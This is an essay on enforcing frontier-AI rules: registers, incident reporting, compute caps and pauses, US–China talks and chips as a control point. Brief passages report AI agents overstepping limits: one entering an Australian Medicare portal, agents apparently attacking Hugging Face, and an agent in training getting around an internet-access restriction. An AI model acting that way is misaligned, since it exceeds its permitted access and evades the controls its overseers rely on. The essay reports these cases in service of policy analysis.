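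Some developers will never register. Regulators have to find them before they can fine them, and a register helps only by ruling out the developers already on it. In *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, Guha, Lawrence and colleagues list evasion among the main institutional problems with registration, along with the volume of filings and coordination between agencies. They are more sceptical of registration than McKernon and colleagues are, and warn that its criteria may not track risk. Finding hidden training requires other methods, such as tracing chips and electricity.

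Finally, an honest developer can't report an incident it doesn't know about. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks on a computer by itself) entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government received a report of this on 10 September, 84 days later. New York's 72-hour deadline might have made no difference because, as Infobae explains, the 72 hours start when a company determines that an incident has happened or learns facts that give it good reason to think so. A company may be late if it noticed what its agent did and said nothing for weeks, but not if it hadn't noticed. An investigator would need the company's internal records to tell which happened.

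The case might not have been reportable. California's definition of a critical safety incident covers deaths and injuries from stolen weights or loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and models that deceive their developers to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe more likely. An agent that entered a health portal and injured nobody could easily fall outside it. A broader definition would cover more such cases, but also many trivial ones that a small office would have to read.

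Other people may notice an incident before the developer does. The operator of a portal can see strange activity in its own logs, and New York will accept reports from the public. Guha and colleagues also favour reporting harmful events to learn about new risks, and their case is strong because such reports don't depend on the developer noticing. But the operator may not know that the visitor was an AI agent, or whose agent it was. The developer would still have to keep records of what its agents did and match them to the complaint.

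### Why banks and airlines register

Registers work well in some industries, partly because of the penalties and partly because it is hard to operate without being registered. A company without a banking licence can't lawfully take deposits, and it also can't get the deposit insurance or access to payment systems that its customers would expect. A 1944 treaty requires aircraft on international flights to display their registration marks and carry their certificates. Airports, insurers and lenders have their own reasons to check an aircraft's papers, so an airline that tried to operate an unregistered jet would have problems with them long before a regulator investigated.

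A developer can train a frontier model without registering. It needs chips, electricity, data and skilled staff, and the people who supply them generally don't ask whether it has registered. In return for registration, New York offers the right to do business in the state. That right matters a great deal to OpenAI or Anthropic, much less to a foreign laboratory that gives its weights away, and not at all to a group that wants a model for a crime.

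Requiring customers to check the register, as McKernon and colleagues propose, would make registration more valuable to any company that sells its models. Requiring chip suppliers and cloud companies to check it would go further, because a developer needs chips or cloud computing before it has anything to sell. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's scheme of notices before training works this way. Registration would then be about as hard to avoid as it is for an airline, at least for developers that depend on suppliers who follow the rule.

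Supporters of a register can reply that it doesn't need to catch everyone. Few companies train frontier models, and the authorities already know who they are, because these companies sell to businesses, raise money from investors and announce their models. The point of registering them is to create legal duties and evidence. McKernon and colleagues compare it to the registration of ordinary companies, which have to name someone who can accept legal papers on their behalf. A developer that has filed a statement can't easily claim that it didn't know the law applied. A prosecutor can compare the statement with the company's emails and computer logs, and it is usually easier to prove that a statement was false than that a model was dangerous.

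This reply holds for today's largest companies but is weaker for later entrants. Epoch AI projects that tens to hundreds of models will exceed 10²⁶ FLOP by 2030. Many will come from companies that have already registered, but some will come from smaller ones. According to National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*, a frontier developer with less than $500 million in revenue has to report serious incidents to New York but does not have to register. The office will have to find these developers some other way.

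## Banning, capping or pausing development

New York's register will miss some small developers, which the state can tolerate. An authority enforcing a ban, cap or pause mostly can't tolerate such gaps, so people who propose blanket restrictions have had to work out how it would find and stop everyone.

### The restrictions on offer

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from AI, published an open letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at every mental task. More than 50,000 people signed the letter, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*. The prohibition would last until scientists broadly agreed on a safe way to proceed and the public supported it. An inspector couldn't enforce it as written, because nobody can tell from a half-finished training run whether the result will be superintelligent.

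A cap on training compute gives inspectors something to measure. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025), contains a draft treaty built around such a cap. A coalition led by the United States and China would enforce it. The restrictions would end only after researchers had spent years successfully solving problems in keeping AI under control, which could take decades.

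A pause is a cap that is meant to be lifted sooner. In *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025) describe a "Compute Pause Button", a temporary halt to training above a threshold. Governments would enforce it with limits built into chips, a register of who holds them and controls on chip production. Al Ramiah and colleagues admit that the hardware changes aren't ready. A pause also leaves the chips, staff and partly trained models in place, so the enforcer has to monitor people who could restart within days.

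Koopmanschap and Barten collected the figures from four proposals, including *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of physicist Anthony Aguirre's essay *Keep the Future Human*. The table's third column assumes the speed Meta got from its H100s.

| Proposal | No training above | H100s to reach the cap in 90 days | Lower tier | Limit on computing speed |
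|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10²⁴ FLOP | about 320 | approval and monitoring from 10²² | only monitored sites may exceed 16 H100-equivalents |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ FLOP | about 3,200 | none set | none set |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 320,000 | licence from 10²⁵ | ban above 10¹⁹ FLOP per second, licence from 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ FLOP | about 320,000 | reports from 10²⁵ | ban above 10²⁰ FLOP per second, reports from 10¹⁸ |

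Koopmanschap and Barten list Aguirre's 10²⁵ as a licensing threshold, but he would require only reports at that level and would tie licences to capability. They list the Pause Button proposal's 10²⁵ as a strict cap, but that paper, which Koopmanschap co-wrote, also mentions it as an initial ceiling that would bring closer scrutiny.

The lowest cap is a thousand times smaller than the highest because the proposals have different aims. Scher and colleagues want to stop general AI from getting more capable. Their cap is below the compute used to train DeepSeek-R1 (about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP) and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120B (about 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP). People could keep using both models, but nobody could train another with that much compute. MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* explains that nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model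 needs, and that by the time any treaty takes effect, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP will produce a better model than it does now. Aguirre mainly wants to prevent a runaway to superintelligence. He accepts that unless a compute cap is quite low, it probably won't prevent human-level AI that could seriously disrupt society, and he would handle that risk through legal liability and licensing.

Limits on computing speed support a cap by making it slower to violate. Scher and colleagues would limit clusters to 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025. A cluster that size would take about five years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, where their ban begins, but only 18 days to reach 10²² FLOP, where they start to require approval. The size limit therefore protects the ban much better than the approval requirement. In Miotti's proposal, a cluster limited to 10¹⁹ FLOP per second would need just over three years to reach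 10²⁷ FLOP.

A cap on compute weakens as training methods improve, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that advances general AI. They estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to do this research. Governments would interview these researchers, protect whistleblowers and use their intelligence services. Inspectors would check that permitted training runs used only approved methods, since an unfamiliar method would be evidence of forbidden research. Scher and colleagues concede that banning research is normally a bad idea. The ban would also be very hard to enforce, because a researcher can work out an improvement on paper and test it on a few chips.

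### Three jobs for the enforcer

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three jobs. The authority's options if its usual methods fail differ a great deal from one job to another.

Enforcement includes keeping monitored facilities within the rules and bringing every new chip under monitoring. In those facilities, inspectors and instruments monitor the chips, and if they can't determine what a machine is doing, the authority can cut power to the whole building. Because so few companies can make advanced AI chips, governments could, as a last resort, halt production until they had a way to track new chips. Cutting power or halting production would be drastic and expensive, but governments could do either if they cared enough.

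The authority must still find existing chips outside monitored facilities. It has no backup if the search misses some, because it can't switch off machines it doesn't know about. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that on the order of a million of the world's 20.2 million AI chips may be unaccounted for. If these chips are about as fast as H100s, a secret developer would need a third of them in one place to reach 10²⁷ FLOP in ninety days, but only one in 3,000 to reach 10²⁴. The strictest cap is therefore the hardest to enforce, though it leaves the widest margin for error about which models are dangerous. The search has to succeed only once, when the agreement begins, if all new chips go to monitored facilities afterwards.

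Scher and colleagues argue that hidden old chips would still matter even if new chips soon far outnumber them, because the danger comes from the number of unmonitored chips, whatever their share of the total. They also reject relying on owners to declare their chips, because some would refuse, and the US and China would each assume that the other was hiding some.

A duty on known companies requires much less monitoring than a cap. California already knows who its largest developers are, and it can check their reports by auditing them or hearing from their employees, without tracking chips. Under a cap, the same companies would have to give up their next product, and they would want proof that nobody else was building it.

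Koopmanschap and Barten don't work out how the US and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, or what should happen once someone finds a violation. Both questions are about what governments are willing to do, and Koonin thinks this is where restrictions fail.

### Why governments might not hold to a restriction

Koonin doubts that anyone can detect forbidden training, but much of his argument would hold even if detection were perfect. He argues that governments keep agreements while the burden seems small and abandon them once it becomes visible. His main comparison is with the Kyoto, Copenhagen and Paris agreements on greenhouse gases. Cutting emissions imposes immediate costs on particular industries at home, while the rest of the world shares any benefit, and countries have withdrawn or quietly revised their targets. He thinks governments have an even stronger reason to cheat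 on AI agreements, and one that grows as models improve, because better models also help with intelligence, cyber operations and military planning.

He also expects a treaty to restrain some countries more than others. Open research and the rule of law make compliance visible in a democracy, while an authoritarian state can sign and then continue development in secret, so the treaty would restrain only the countries that kept it. This part of his argument does depend on violations being hard to detect, because much of the imbalance would disappear if inspectors could see as much in China as in the US.

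A state that leaves an agreement openly is harder to deal with than one that cheats in secret. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their methods for catching secret violations wouldn't prevent open ones, which they would answer with sanctions, export controls and, if necessary, disruption of the project. A country with 320,000 H100s in monitored buildings could expel the inspectors and finish a run of 10²⁷ FLOP ninety days later, which leaves little time for sanctions to work. Scher and colleagues note that if the coalition dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a country might need a decade or more to rebuild. They decided against this because people would lose the safe uses of today's AI.

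Restrictions in one country may also push the work elsewhere. Koonin makes this point about companies, and Aguirre agrees that developers can generally get around a local ban by moving, but he sees this as a reason for an international agreement. Scher and colleagues estimated in 2025 that if the US paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. If both countries paused but didn't enforce the pause elsewhere, they expected another country to catch up in perhaps a couple of years. The newsletter writer mtslive suggests in *America First* that the US might be able to slow down alone because no other country can produce a frontier model, though such a lead allows a delay only until a rival catches up.

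Finally, Koonin doubts that any government could restrict AI for long against domestic opposition. Few people lose anything when their country gives up nuclear weapons, but a country that restrains AI may give up better cancer diagnosis, faster drug development and higher crop yields, so doctors, farmers and software developers would all have reasons to object. He adds that public anger about AI in the US is mostly about its uses and energy needs, so it gives politicians little support for limiting development.

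Under the MIRI treaty, doctors could keep the AI they already have, and developers could still build specialised systems, such as those for self-driving cars. But people would still lose any benefits that more capable general models might have brought, and this loss would grow every year. Scher and colleagues acknowledge these forgone benefits, the loss of the American lead, and the costs to industry and financial markets. They accept them because they consider even a 10% chance of human extinction intolerable. A voter who thinks that chance is tiny has little reason to accept the same losses.

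### Limits that each side can check

On 28 July 2026, employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". Senior executives were among those who signed (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it. The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. They didn't ask for a pause (The Decoder, *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*). According to the statement, competition discourages companies and countries from slowing down alone.

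Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies' position to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Both therefore carry on, although they would be better off if both slowed down. A treaty between such rivals needs penalties large enough to outweigh the expected gain from cheating. But two rivals may each be willing to slow down as long as the other does, and carry on only because they fear being cheated. Inspections can remove that fear. They do less to restrain a government that wants the lead for its own sake, because someone still has to punish it after inspectors catch it cheating.

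Koonin thinks governments want to lead in AI. *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, predicts that they will become more afraid of it. The commentary argues that mass unemployment, terrorists armed with AI and AI agents acting on their own would hurt both countries, whichever of them built the models. Such a shock could make both governments want a slowdown at about the same time.

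The commentary also disputes the claim in the employees' statement that the world lacks the tools. It proposes that the US and China place inspectors in each other's AI companies. The inspectors could enter offices and data centres and read, but not change, internal messages, work logs, code and records of chip use. Most companies already collect this information, and AI agents could help the inspectors search it. The inspectors could then enforce rules that can't be written as a cap on FLOP, such as a limit on how long agents work on AI research without supervision, or a rule that allows extra training that makes a model harder to misuse but not training that makes it much more capable.

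One objection is that no company would open its files to a rival state. The commentary replies that companies' secrets already leak through staff who change jobs, and that foreign spies can steal much of the rest. That is unlikely to persuade a company that has spent heavily on security, and handing over the files would also help a rival that currently has to work to steal them. The commentary's best precedent is nuclear arms control, in which American and Russian inspectors visited each other's bases for more than two decades and counted warheads, but counting warheads is easier than judging whether a piece of code is forbidden research.

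Inspectors inside known companies would also miss hidden ones. To find those, the commentary relies on comparing chip makers' sales records with the chips that companies declare, backed up by satellite images and electricity data. This comparison could show that chips are missing, but not where they are. The proposal is most convincing for large, well-known companies, which do most of the work at the frontier.

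Some American politicians want AI companies to agree on a pace for development without waiting for a treaty. In early September 2026, the lead sponsors of what they called the three strongest state laws on frontier AI urged laboratories to establish a "Mutually Agreed Pacing Framework" immediately (New York State Assembly, 2026).

### What the US and China have agreed

Later that month, President Trump and President Xi agreed to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting incidents to each other. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the next exchange was due by November. According to ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), the White House calls the talks the Super Intelligence Dialogue, using Trump's preferred term for AI, while China calls them the AI Dialogue.

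On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to share methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI and not to let AI take major military actions on its own (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026). He also said the US would restrict sales of advanced AI chips to China.

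None of these accounts mentions a cap on training, inspectors or a count of chips. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump said the US opposed "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI, as quoted in The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026). Trump and Xi were due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

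So far, the talks fit Koonin's expectations better than those of the treaty's supporters. He considers a comprehensive treaty futile but favours narrow agreements on matters such as autonomous weapons, and the Shenzhen statement is close to such an agreement. Scher and colleagues could answer that their plan starts with openness and confidence-building and adds restrictions later. An incident channel would be a reasonable first step, but the talks could just as easily go no further.

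### Partial restraints in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training in 2026 without a treaty. In July, OpenAI found that its agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that OpenAI paused some of the reinforcement learning for its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic reported in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In September, an OpenAI agent in training got around a restriction on internet access. OpenAI then paused training of its latest models and would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported.

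These pauses stopped particular training runs, and Reuters reported that OpenAI also shelved a model it had planned to release in October, but frontier development continued. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than a week after ending its hold on the large run, and Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, days into OpenAI's second pause. Each company chose what to stop and when to restart, and no rival had to join in. The episode is good evidence that a developer can halt a large run at short notice when it wants to, but it provides little evidence about whether a government could make an unwilling developer do the same.

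In 2026, Texas paused its approvals for connecting data centres to the electricity grid. Such a pause can delay the large sites that future training runs will need. It doesn't stop training at sites that already have power, and a developer can look for a site in another state or generate its own electricity. It is also an imprecise way to restrain AI, because a grid connection limits how much power a building can draw, not what its chips compute. But unlike the companies' pauses, it didn't depend on the developers' consent, because the state was withholding approvals they needed.

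## Choosing a control point

The grid connections that Texas held back are an example of a control point, something that an activity needs and an authority can observe and withhold. An authority enforcing a rule on frontier AI could consider several others, from training data to the machines that make chips.

### Five tests

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the best input to regulate because frontier models depend on it and it has four properties that make it governable. The UN Scientific Advisory Board uses the same five points, which can serve as tests for any proposed control point.

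A control point has to be something developers can't easily replace, or withholding it won't stop them. Developers keep paying for more compute, which is evidence that they need it. Sastry and colleagues report that the compute behind notable AI systems grew by a factor of 350 million over 13 years, doubling about every six months. The amount of computing a dollar buys doubled only every two to two and a half years, so most of the growth came from spending more on chips.

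The authority must also be able to detect the input, or developers will use it unnoticed. It must be able to withhold the input from developers, which economists call excludability. Chips do well here because a chip busy with one developer's work can't do another's at the same time, whereas any number of people can use the same data. The authority must be able to count the input, both to set a threshold and to notice when some is missing. It also helps if there are few suppliers, because the authority can then deal with a handful of companies instead of thousands of buyers.

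The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman describe two powers that come from controlling a hub such as the SWIFT payment-messaging system. The controller can watch what passes through the hub and cut users off. TRENDS's *The Compute Hierarchy* applies Farrell and Newman's work to AI. A control point may offer one power without much of the other. For example, the company that makes the most advanced chip-making machines can refuse to sell them, but it doesn't learn what anyone later trains on the chips those machines produce.

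### Data, methods, people and weights

Developers need data to train a model, but data is hard to control because they can copy it, collect it from the web or generate it with another model. Sales of expert-written training data are easier to monitor. *Mapping AI Policy* (Curl and Rozenshtein, 2026) cites a market profile in which two companies, Scale AI and Surge AI, supply this data to roughly a dozen frontier laboratories. A regulator could ask both companies what each customer buys. But a developer could switch to an offshore supplier, and a US restriction might conflict with the First Amendment, because the Supreme Court has treated creating and sharing information as speech.

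Algorithms are even harder to withhold. In the 1970s, the US government tried and failed to restrict access to the RSA encryption method. Sastry and colleagues use this case to show that removing the original paper achieves little once a method is public.

Skilled people are scarce and have employers, so an authority can find many of them. But it can't easily compare them, because the usual measures of a scientist's output, such as citation counts, favour older researchers and vary between fields. Privacy and freedom of association also rightly limit how closely a democracy can supervise them. Skilled people can withhold their work themselves. Google gave up a Pentagon contract, Project Maven, after its employees protested, though the protest depended on the employees' views and not on a regulator's.

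Only a few companies have the weights of frontier models, and each can guard its own until someone steals them or the company publishes them. But weights don't exist until training begins, so withholding them can't stop a developer from training a model from scratch.

| Candidate | Needed for frontier training | Easy to detect | Easy to withhold | Easy to count | Few suppliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
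| Data | high | low | medium | medium | low |
| Algorithms | high | low | low | medium | medium |
| Skilled people | high | medium | medium | low | medium |
| Weights | low | low | medium | low | high |
| AI chips | high | high | high | high | high |
| Chip-making machines | high, for new chips | high | high | high | high |
| High-bandwidth memory | high, for new chips | medium | high | high | high |
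| Electricity | high | high, at large sites | medium | high | low |
| Cloud services | medium | high | high | high | medium |
| Hosted access | low | high | high | high | high |

Sastry and colleagues scored the first five rows on the last four tests. They rated compute as a whole, and the table uses that rating for AI chips. The remaining scores are rough judgements based on the evidence on each candidate. A given regulator may be unable to use a candidate with high scores. New York, for example, has no authority over a factory in Taiwan.

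### Electricity, cloud services and hosted access

Large data centres can't hide their electricity use from their utility. But there are many utilities, and one that disconnects a data centre also stops any harmless work being done there.

Cloud providers are a more precise control point. Amazon Web Services, Microsoft Azure and Google Cloud own much of the hardware that developers rent, and they already measure each customer's use for billing. Curl and Rozenshtein add that a provider can cut off a customer at once, while restrictions on chip sales take time to have an effect. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out that other industries already check identities, as airlines do with passengers and banks do with customers.

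Enforcing rules through computing providers has drawbacks. Close tracking of a customer's work could expose trade secrets, and officials could use the power to cut off companies they dislike. A developer can also rent from a provider in another country. The richest companies, such as Google and Meta, own their data centres, so no outside provider can refuse them service.

Hosted access, the use of a model through its developer's servers, is the easiest thing on the list to withdraw. The ChinaTalk podcast episode "Live Tuesday, Dark by Friday" discusses why President Trump took Fable, an Anthropic model, offline. Withdrawing access stops people using a model, but the developer still has the weights and can train the next one. It also gives customers a reason to leave. Lawfare argues that the prospect of losing access overnight encourages governments and businesses to choose models that nobody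 can switch off. It reports that on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, Chinese open-weight models grew from under 2% of traffic in late 2024 to about 61% of use among the top models in 2026. Their low price presumably matters too.

### How AI chips are made

AI chips score well partly because very few companies can make them.

The first stage in producing AI chips is design, where Nvidia has between 80% and 95% of the market, according to Curl and Rozenshtein. AMD also sells AI chips, while Google and Amazon design their own with help from specialist firms. According to Epoch AI, Broadcom is Google's long-standing partner, and Marvell and Alchip have supported Amazon.

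None of these designers manufactures the chips. A factory prints the circuits onto a silicon disc called a wafer by shining light through a pattern. The finest circuits need extreme ultraviolet light, which has a very short wavelength, and the Dutch company ASML makes all the machines that use it. ASML and its suppliers spent decades and billions of dollars developing them, so a competitor can't appear quickly.

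The Taiwanese company TSMC uses these machines to make about 90% of the world's advanced chips. Each wafer holds many pieces of silicon, called dies, which do the calculations.

An AI chip also needs memory to hold the model's parameters while it works on them. This is high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked memory chips placed beside the calculating die so that data travels only a short distance. Three companies make it: SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea, and Micron in the US.

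Finally, the die and the memory have to go into one package. TSMC does this with a process called CoWoS, which sets them side by side on a thin layer of silicon that carries the wiring. Ordinary packaging can't fit in enough connections. Koopmanschap and Barten say no alternative matches TSMC's scale or its yield (the share of packages that work).

An authority seeking to restrict AI without cutting off phones and laptops would do better to focus on memory and packaging than on dies. Epoch AI's *AI chip supply chain constraints* estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used more than 90% of the world's high-bandwidth memory and CoWoS capacity by value in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced dies. The other dies went into phones, personal computers and network equipment. This gap may shrink because Nvidia's Rubin chips use a newer process and AI will need a larger share of the most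 advanced factories.

Memory is also the scarcest of the three. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) reports that packaging held up production in late 2024 and early 2025, and that memory then became the bottleneck and should remain so through 2027. By the end of 2025, memory made up about two-thirds of the four designers' component spending, up from half at the start of 2024. Some customers have reportedly offered to pay for SK Hynix's new production lines. All three memory makers have effectively sold out, so they know where their output is going.

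The nuclear industry is less concentrated than the AI supply chain. Belfield's *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that each good that nuclear exporters have agreed to control has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three.

### What China can make for itself

The companies that matter most are in the US, the Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea. That gives the US and its allies a strong position, but it doesn't determine what China can do alone.

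SMIC, China's most advanced chip manufacturer, can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines. It can reach the somewhat older 7-nanometre standard with an earlier type of machine, which has to print the pattern in several passes. An issue brief from ICLE, an American law and economics centre, cites an estimate that export controls held SMIC's output at this standard to the "low tens of thousands" of wafers a month, instead of the hundreds of thousands it had planned. SMIC may have expanded since.

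Even the low figure is large compared with what a single training run needs. A run of 10²⁶ FLOP in ninety days takes about 32,000 H100s. If, as a guess, one SMIC wafer yields 20 working AI chips and each chip has a third of an H100's speed, the run would need 96,000 chips, or 4,800 wafers. That is about two weeks' output at 10,000 wafers a month. SMIC's other customers also want those wafers, but a government that cared enough could put its own project first.

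Memory is the tighter limit, because US export controls have stopped the three makers from selling high-bandwidth memory to China. Chinese buyers seem to have anticipated the controls. Epoch AI estimates that Samsung alone shipped them 7 million stacks in December 2024, enough for 875,000 chips at eight stacks per chip.

China also has foreign chips that it bought or rented. The Next Web (2026) reports that a United Nations scientific panel estimates that the US has about three-quarters of the computing power of the leading AI supercomputers and China has about 15%. So the US and its allies can use the supply chain to limit the number and size of China's large runs. Those limits probably can't stop China from doing a run of 10²⁶ FLOP, so a worldwide cap at that level would need China's agreement.

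### Koonin's case that AI has no control point

Koonin denies that any of this amounts to a chokepoint. His argument has five premises:

1. Data centres serve many purposes. One that trains a language model differs from one that places advertisements or models the weather "only in degree, not in kind".
2. AI chips are on open sale.
3. Weights are files, which people can copy and send anywhere.
4. The methods are in the open literature, and researchers in almost every country know them.
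5. Training gives off no signal that an outsider could recognise. There is nothing like the tremor from a bomb test or the traces of radioactive material that nuclear work can leave in the air.

He concludes that inspectors would have nothing to inspect, and he supports this with two comparisons.

One comparison is with nuclear weapons. To make one, a state needs either plutonium from a reactor or uranium enriched in the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Enrichment takes large centrifuge plants that satellites can see, and inspectors can follow the raw material from the mines through the processing works. Iraq, Libya and North Korea all evaded the International Atomic Energy Agency for a time, but Koonin thinks the system has worked tolerably well because nobody can download enriched uranium.

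Koonin treats biological weapons as an intermediate case. A capable laboratory is small and easy to hide, but many laboratories order custom DNA from companies that can check each order against a list of dangerous sequences. A state preparing an attack might also test the agent on animals or people, or vaccinate its own population first, which other states could notice. Koonin sees DNA screening as a good model for agreements on narrow, dangerous uses of AI. He adds that AI is already weakening this screening, because models can help people design harmful sequences that aren't on any list.

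### How far the comparisons hold

Sastry and colleagues also compare AI with uranium, but are more hopeful. They liken chips to centrifuges and data centres to enrichment plants. Both kinds of facility are expensive to build, and both turn a common material into something powerful. An inspector can count the equipment in either and calculate the shortest time in which it could produce a forbidden amount, which nuclear inspectors call the breakout time. For 32,000 H100s and a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP, the breakout time is about ninety days.

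They also say where the comparison fails, and two of the failures support Koonin's argument. Chips aren't radioactive, so a radiation detector at a port won't find them. Leaked nuclear secrets also do much less damage than leaked weights, because someone with a bomb design still has to obtain uranium, while someone with the weights can skip training. The comparison therefore works until the end of the training run, but largely fails after that.

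Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification*, studies how states have checked one another's compliance with three types of nuclear agreement. He concludes that, with certain preparations, the foreseeable difficulties of checking AI development on thousands of specialised chips would be no worse than those the states managed. Governments have mostly not made these preparations.

DNA screening is closer to AI than Koonin allows. A company that receives an order for a dangerous sequence can refuse it before any harm is done, and so can a cloud provider that receives an order for 32,000 chips. But the DNA company can see from the sequence what the customer wants to make. The cloud provider learns only how much computing the customer wants, so it would have to ask what the computing was for and then find a way to check the answer.

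### The premises and a run of 32,000 chips

Koonin's premises look different when they have to cover a ninety-day run on 32,000 H100s, drawing 32 megawatts or more.

A threshold based on the number of AI chips can single out the data centres that matter, even though data centres serve many purposes. Data-centre AI chips made up less than 1% of the high-end chips produced in 2022, and about one in 400,000 of all chips, according to Sastry and colleagues. An inspector can therefore ignore nearly every computer in the world and start with the few buildings that hold AI chips in large numbers.

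The premise is stronger inside those buildings, where the same chips can train one model and answer questions with another (inference). Even there, power use may distinguish training from inference. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports simulations in which a meter on the building's electricity supply caught at least 96% of training runs that the operator had declared as inference but hadn't tried to disguise, with a false-alarm rate of 1%.

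Chips are sold openly, but the manufacturer can still know who buys them, as airliner manufacturers do. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for 16 H100s, the whole set would cost around $1 billion, and Nvidia would notice an order of that size. Sastry and colleagues reported in 2024 that even companies with budgets in the billions waited months or years for large deliveries.

Koonin could make the better argument that 32,000 chips, enough for one such run, are only 0.16% of the world's 20.2 million AI chips. Sellers and inspectors could track 99.8% of all chips and still lose enough for that run. Smugglers already get chips past export controls, so checks have to continue after a chip is sold.

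Koonin is right that anyone can freely copy a model's weights once the training run is over. Before then, there is no finished model to copy, so a developer who wants something better than every available model has to train it or steal it from someone who has.

**Many of the methods are public**, although frontier companies publish less than they used to. Sastry and colleagues contrast GPT-2, which OpenAI released with a fairly full account of how it worked, with GPT-4, about which the company disclosed much less. A developer who knows a method still needs chips to use it. But public research reduces the number of chips needed for a given result, so the public availability of methods matters more each year.

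An ordinary data centre is easy to see, but a patient developer with something to hide has ways to make one less visible. A site drawing 32 megawatts uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of American homes and needs cooling equipment to match. Koopmanschap and Barten say satellites reliably find data centres above about 10 megawatts and may miss smaller ones. A developer could use a site just below that level by taking a year over the training run, or use several smaller sites by splitting the work between them. Some operators might also put their chips underground or inside another industrial plant.

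An AI developer that moved abroad could escape one government's inspectors more easily than it could replace its supply chain. It would still need chips that depend on ASML, TSMC and one of the three memory makers, or else whatever chips China could spare.

### What a credit card buys

Whether a credit card and a cloud account are enough depends on how much computing someone can buy with them. The table assumes that an H100 GPU rents for $2 an hour.

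| Project | Compute | Chips and time | Rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a 32-billion-parameter "student" on a million worked answers | 10²¹ FLOP | 8 H100s for under 4 days | about $1,400 |
| Spend $50,000 on a credit card | 3.6 × 10²² FLOP | 8 H100s for over 4 months | $50,000 |
| Train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15.6 trillion tokens | 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP | about 2,100 H100s for 90 days | about $9 million |
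| Do a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP | about 32,000 H100s for 90 days | about $140 million |

The first row supports Koonin. Someone can train an existing model in a narrow skill for less than the price of a good laptop, and the order would look like thousands of others. Running a large open-weight model isn't much harder. Llama 3.1 405B fits on a single server with eight Nvidia H200 chips, which have 1,128 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory in total. People could still rent such a server under any limit on chip sales.

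The third row is his own example of a model whose training nobody could tell apart from a weather forecast. Training it on as much text as was used for Llama 3.1 405B would occupy about 2,100 chips for three months. A start-up with investors could afford that, but a cloud provider would ask who was paying before it reserved the machines. Using less training text would lower the bill but make the model worse.

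A frontier run costs nearly 3,000 times the credit card's limit. On top of the rent, developers pay for staff, data and failed experiments. A rich criminal or a small state might find the money, but couldn't spend it without several large companies knowing about the order.

So Koonin's claim holds for small models and for copies of existing ones, but not for training at the frontier. A frontier model can later become free to download, though. Control over chips gives an authority its best chance to act before that happens, but it gives very little chance to act afterwards.

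### How the control could wear off

Chips may not remain a good control point. Curl and Rozenshtein, who accept most of the case for using them, list three weaknesses. The approach uses compute as a stand-in for capability, and better training methods weaken the link between the two. A shortage of chips holds back medical research as much as weapons research. And the more governments restrict chips, the more reason buyers have to find substitutes.

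DeepSeek's case shows that software can substitute for restricted hardware. The export rules left the company with Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips. According to ICLE's brief, DeepSeek's engineers set aside 20 of the 132 processing units on each chip to manage traffic between chips, programming them at a lower level than Nvidia's usual software allows. DeepSeek still needed a large number of Nvidia chips, so the case is better evidence that software can weaken controls than that developers can ignore them.

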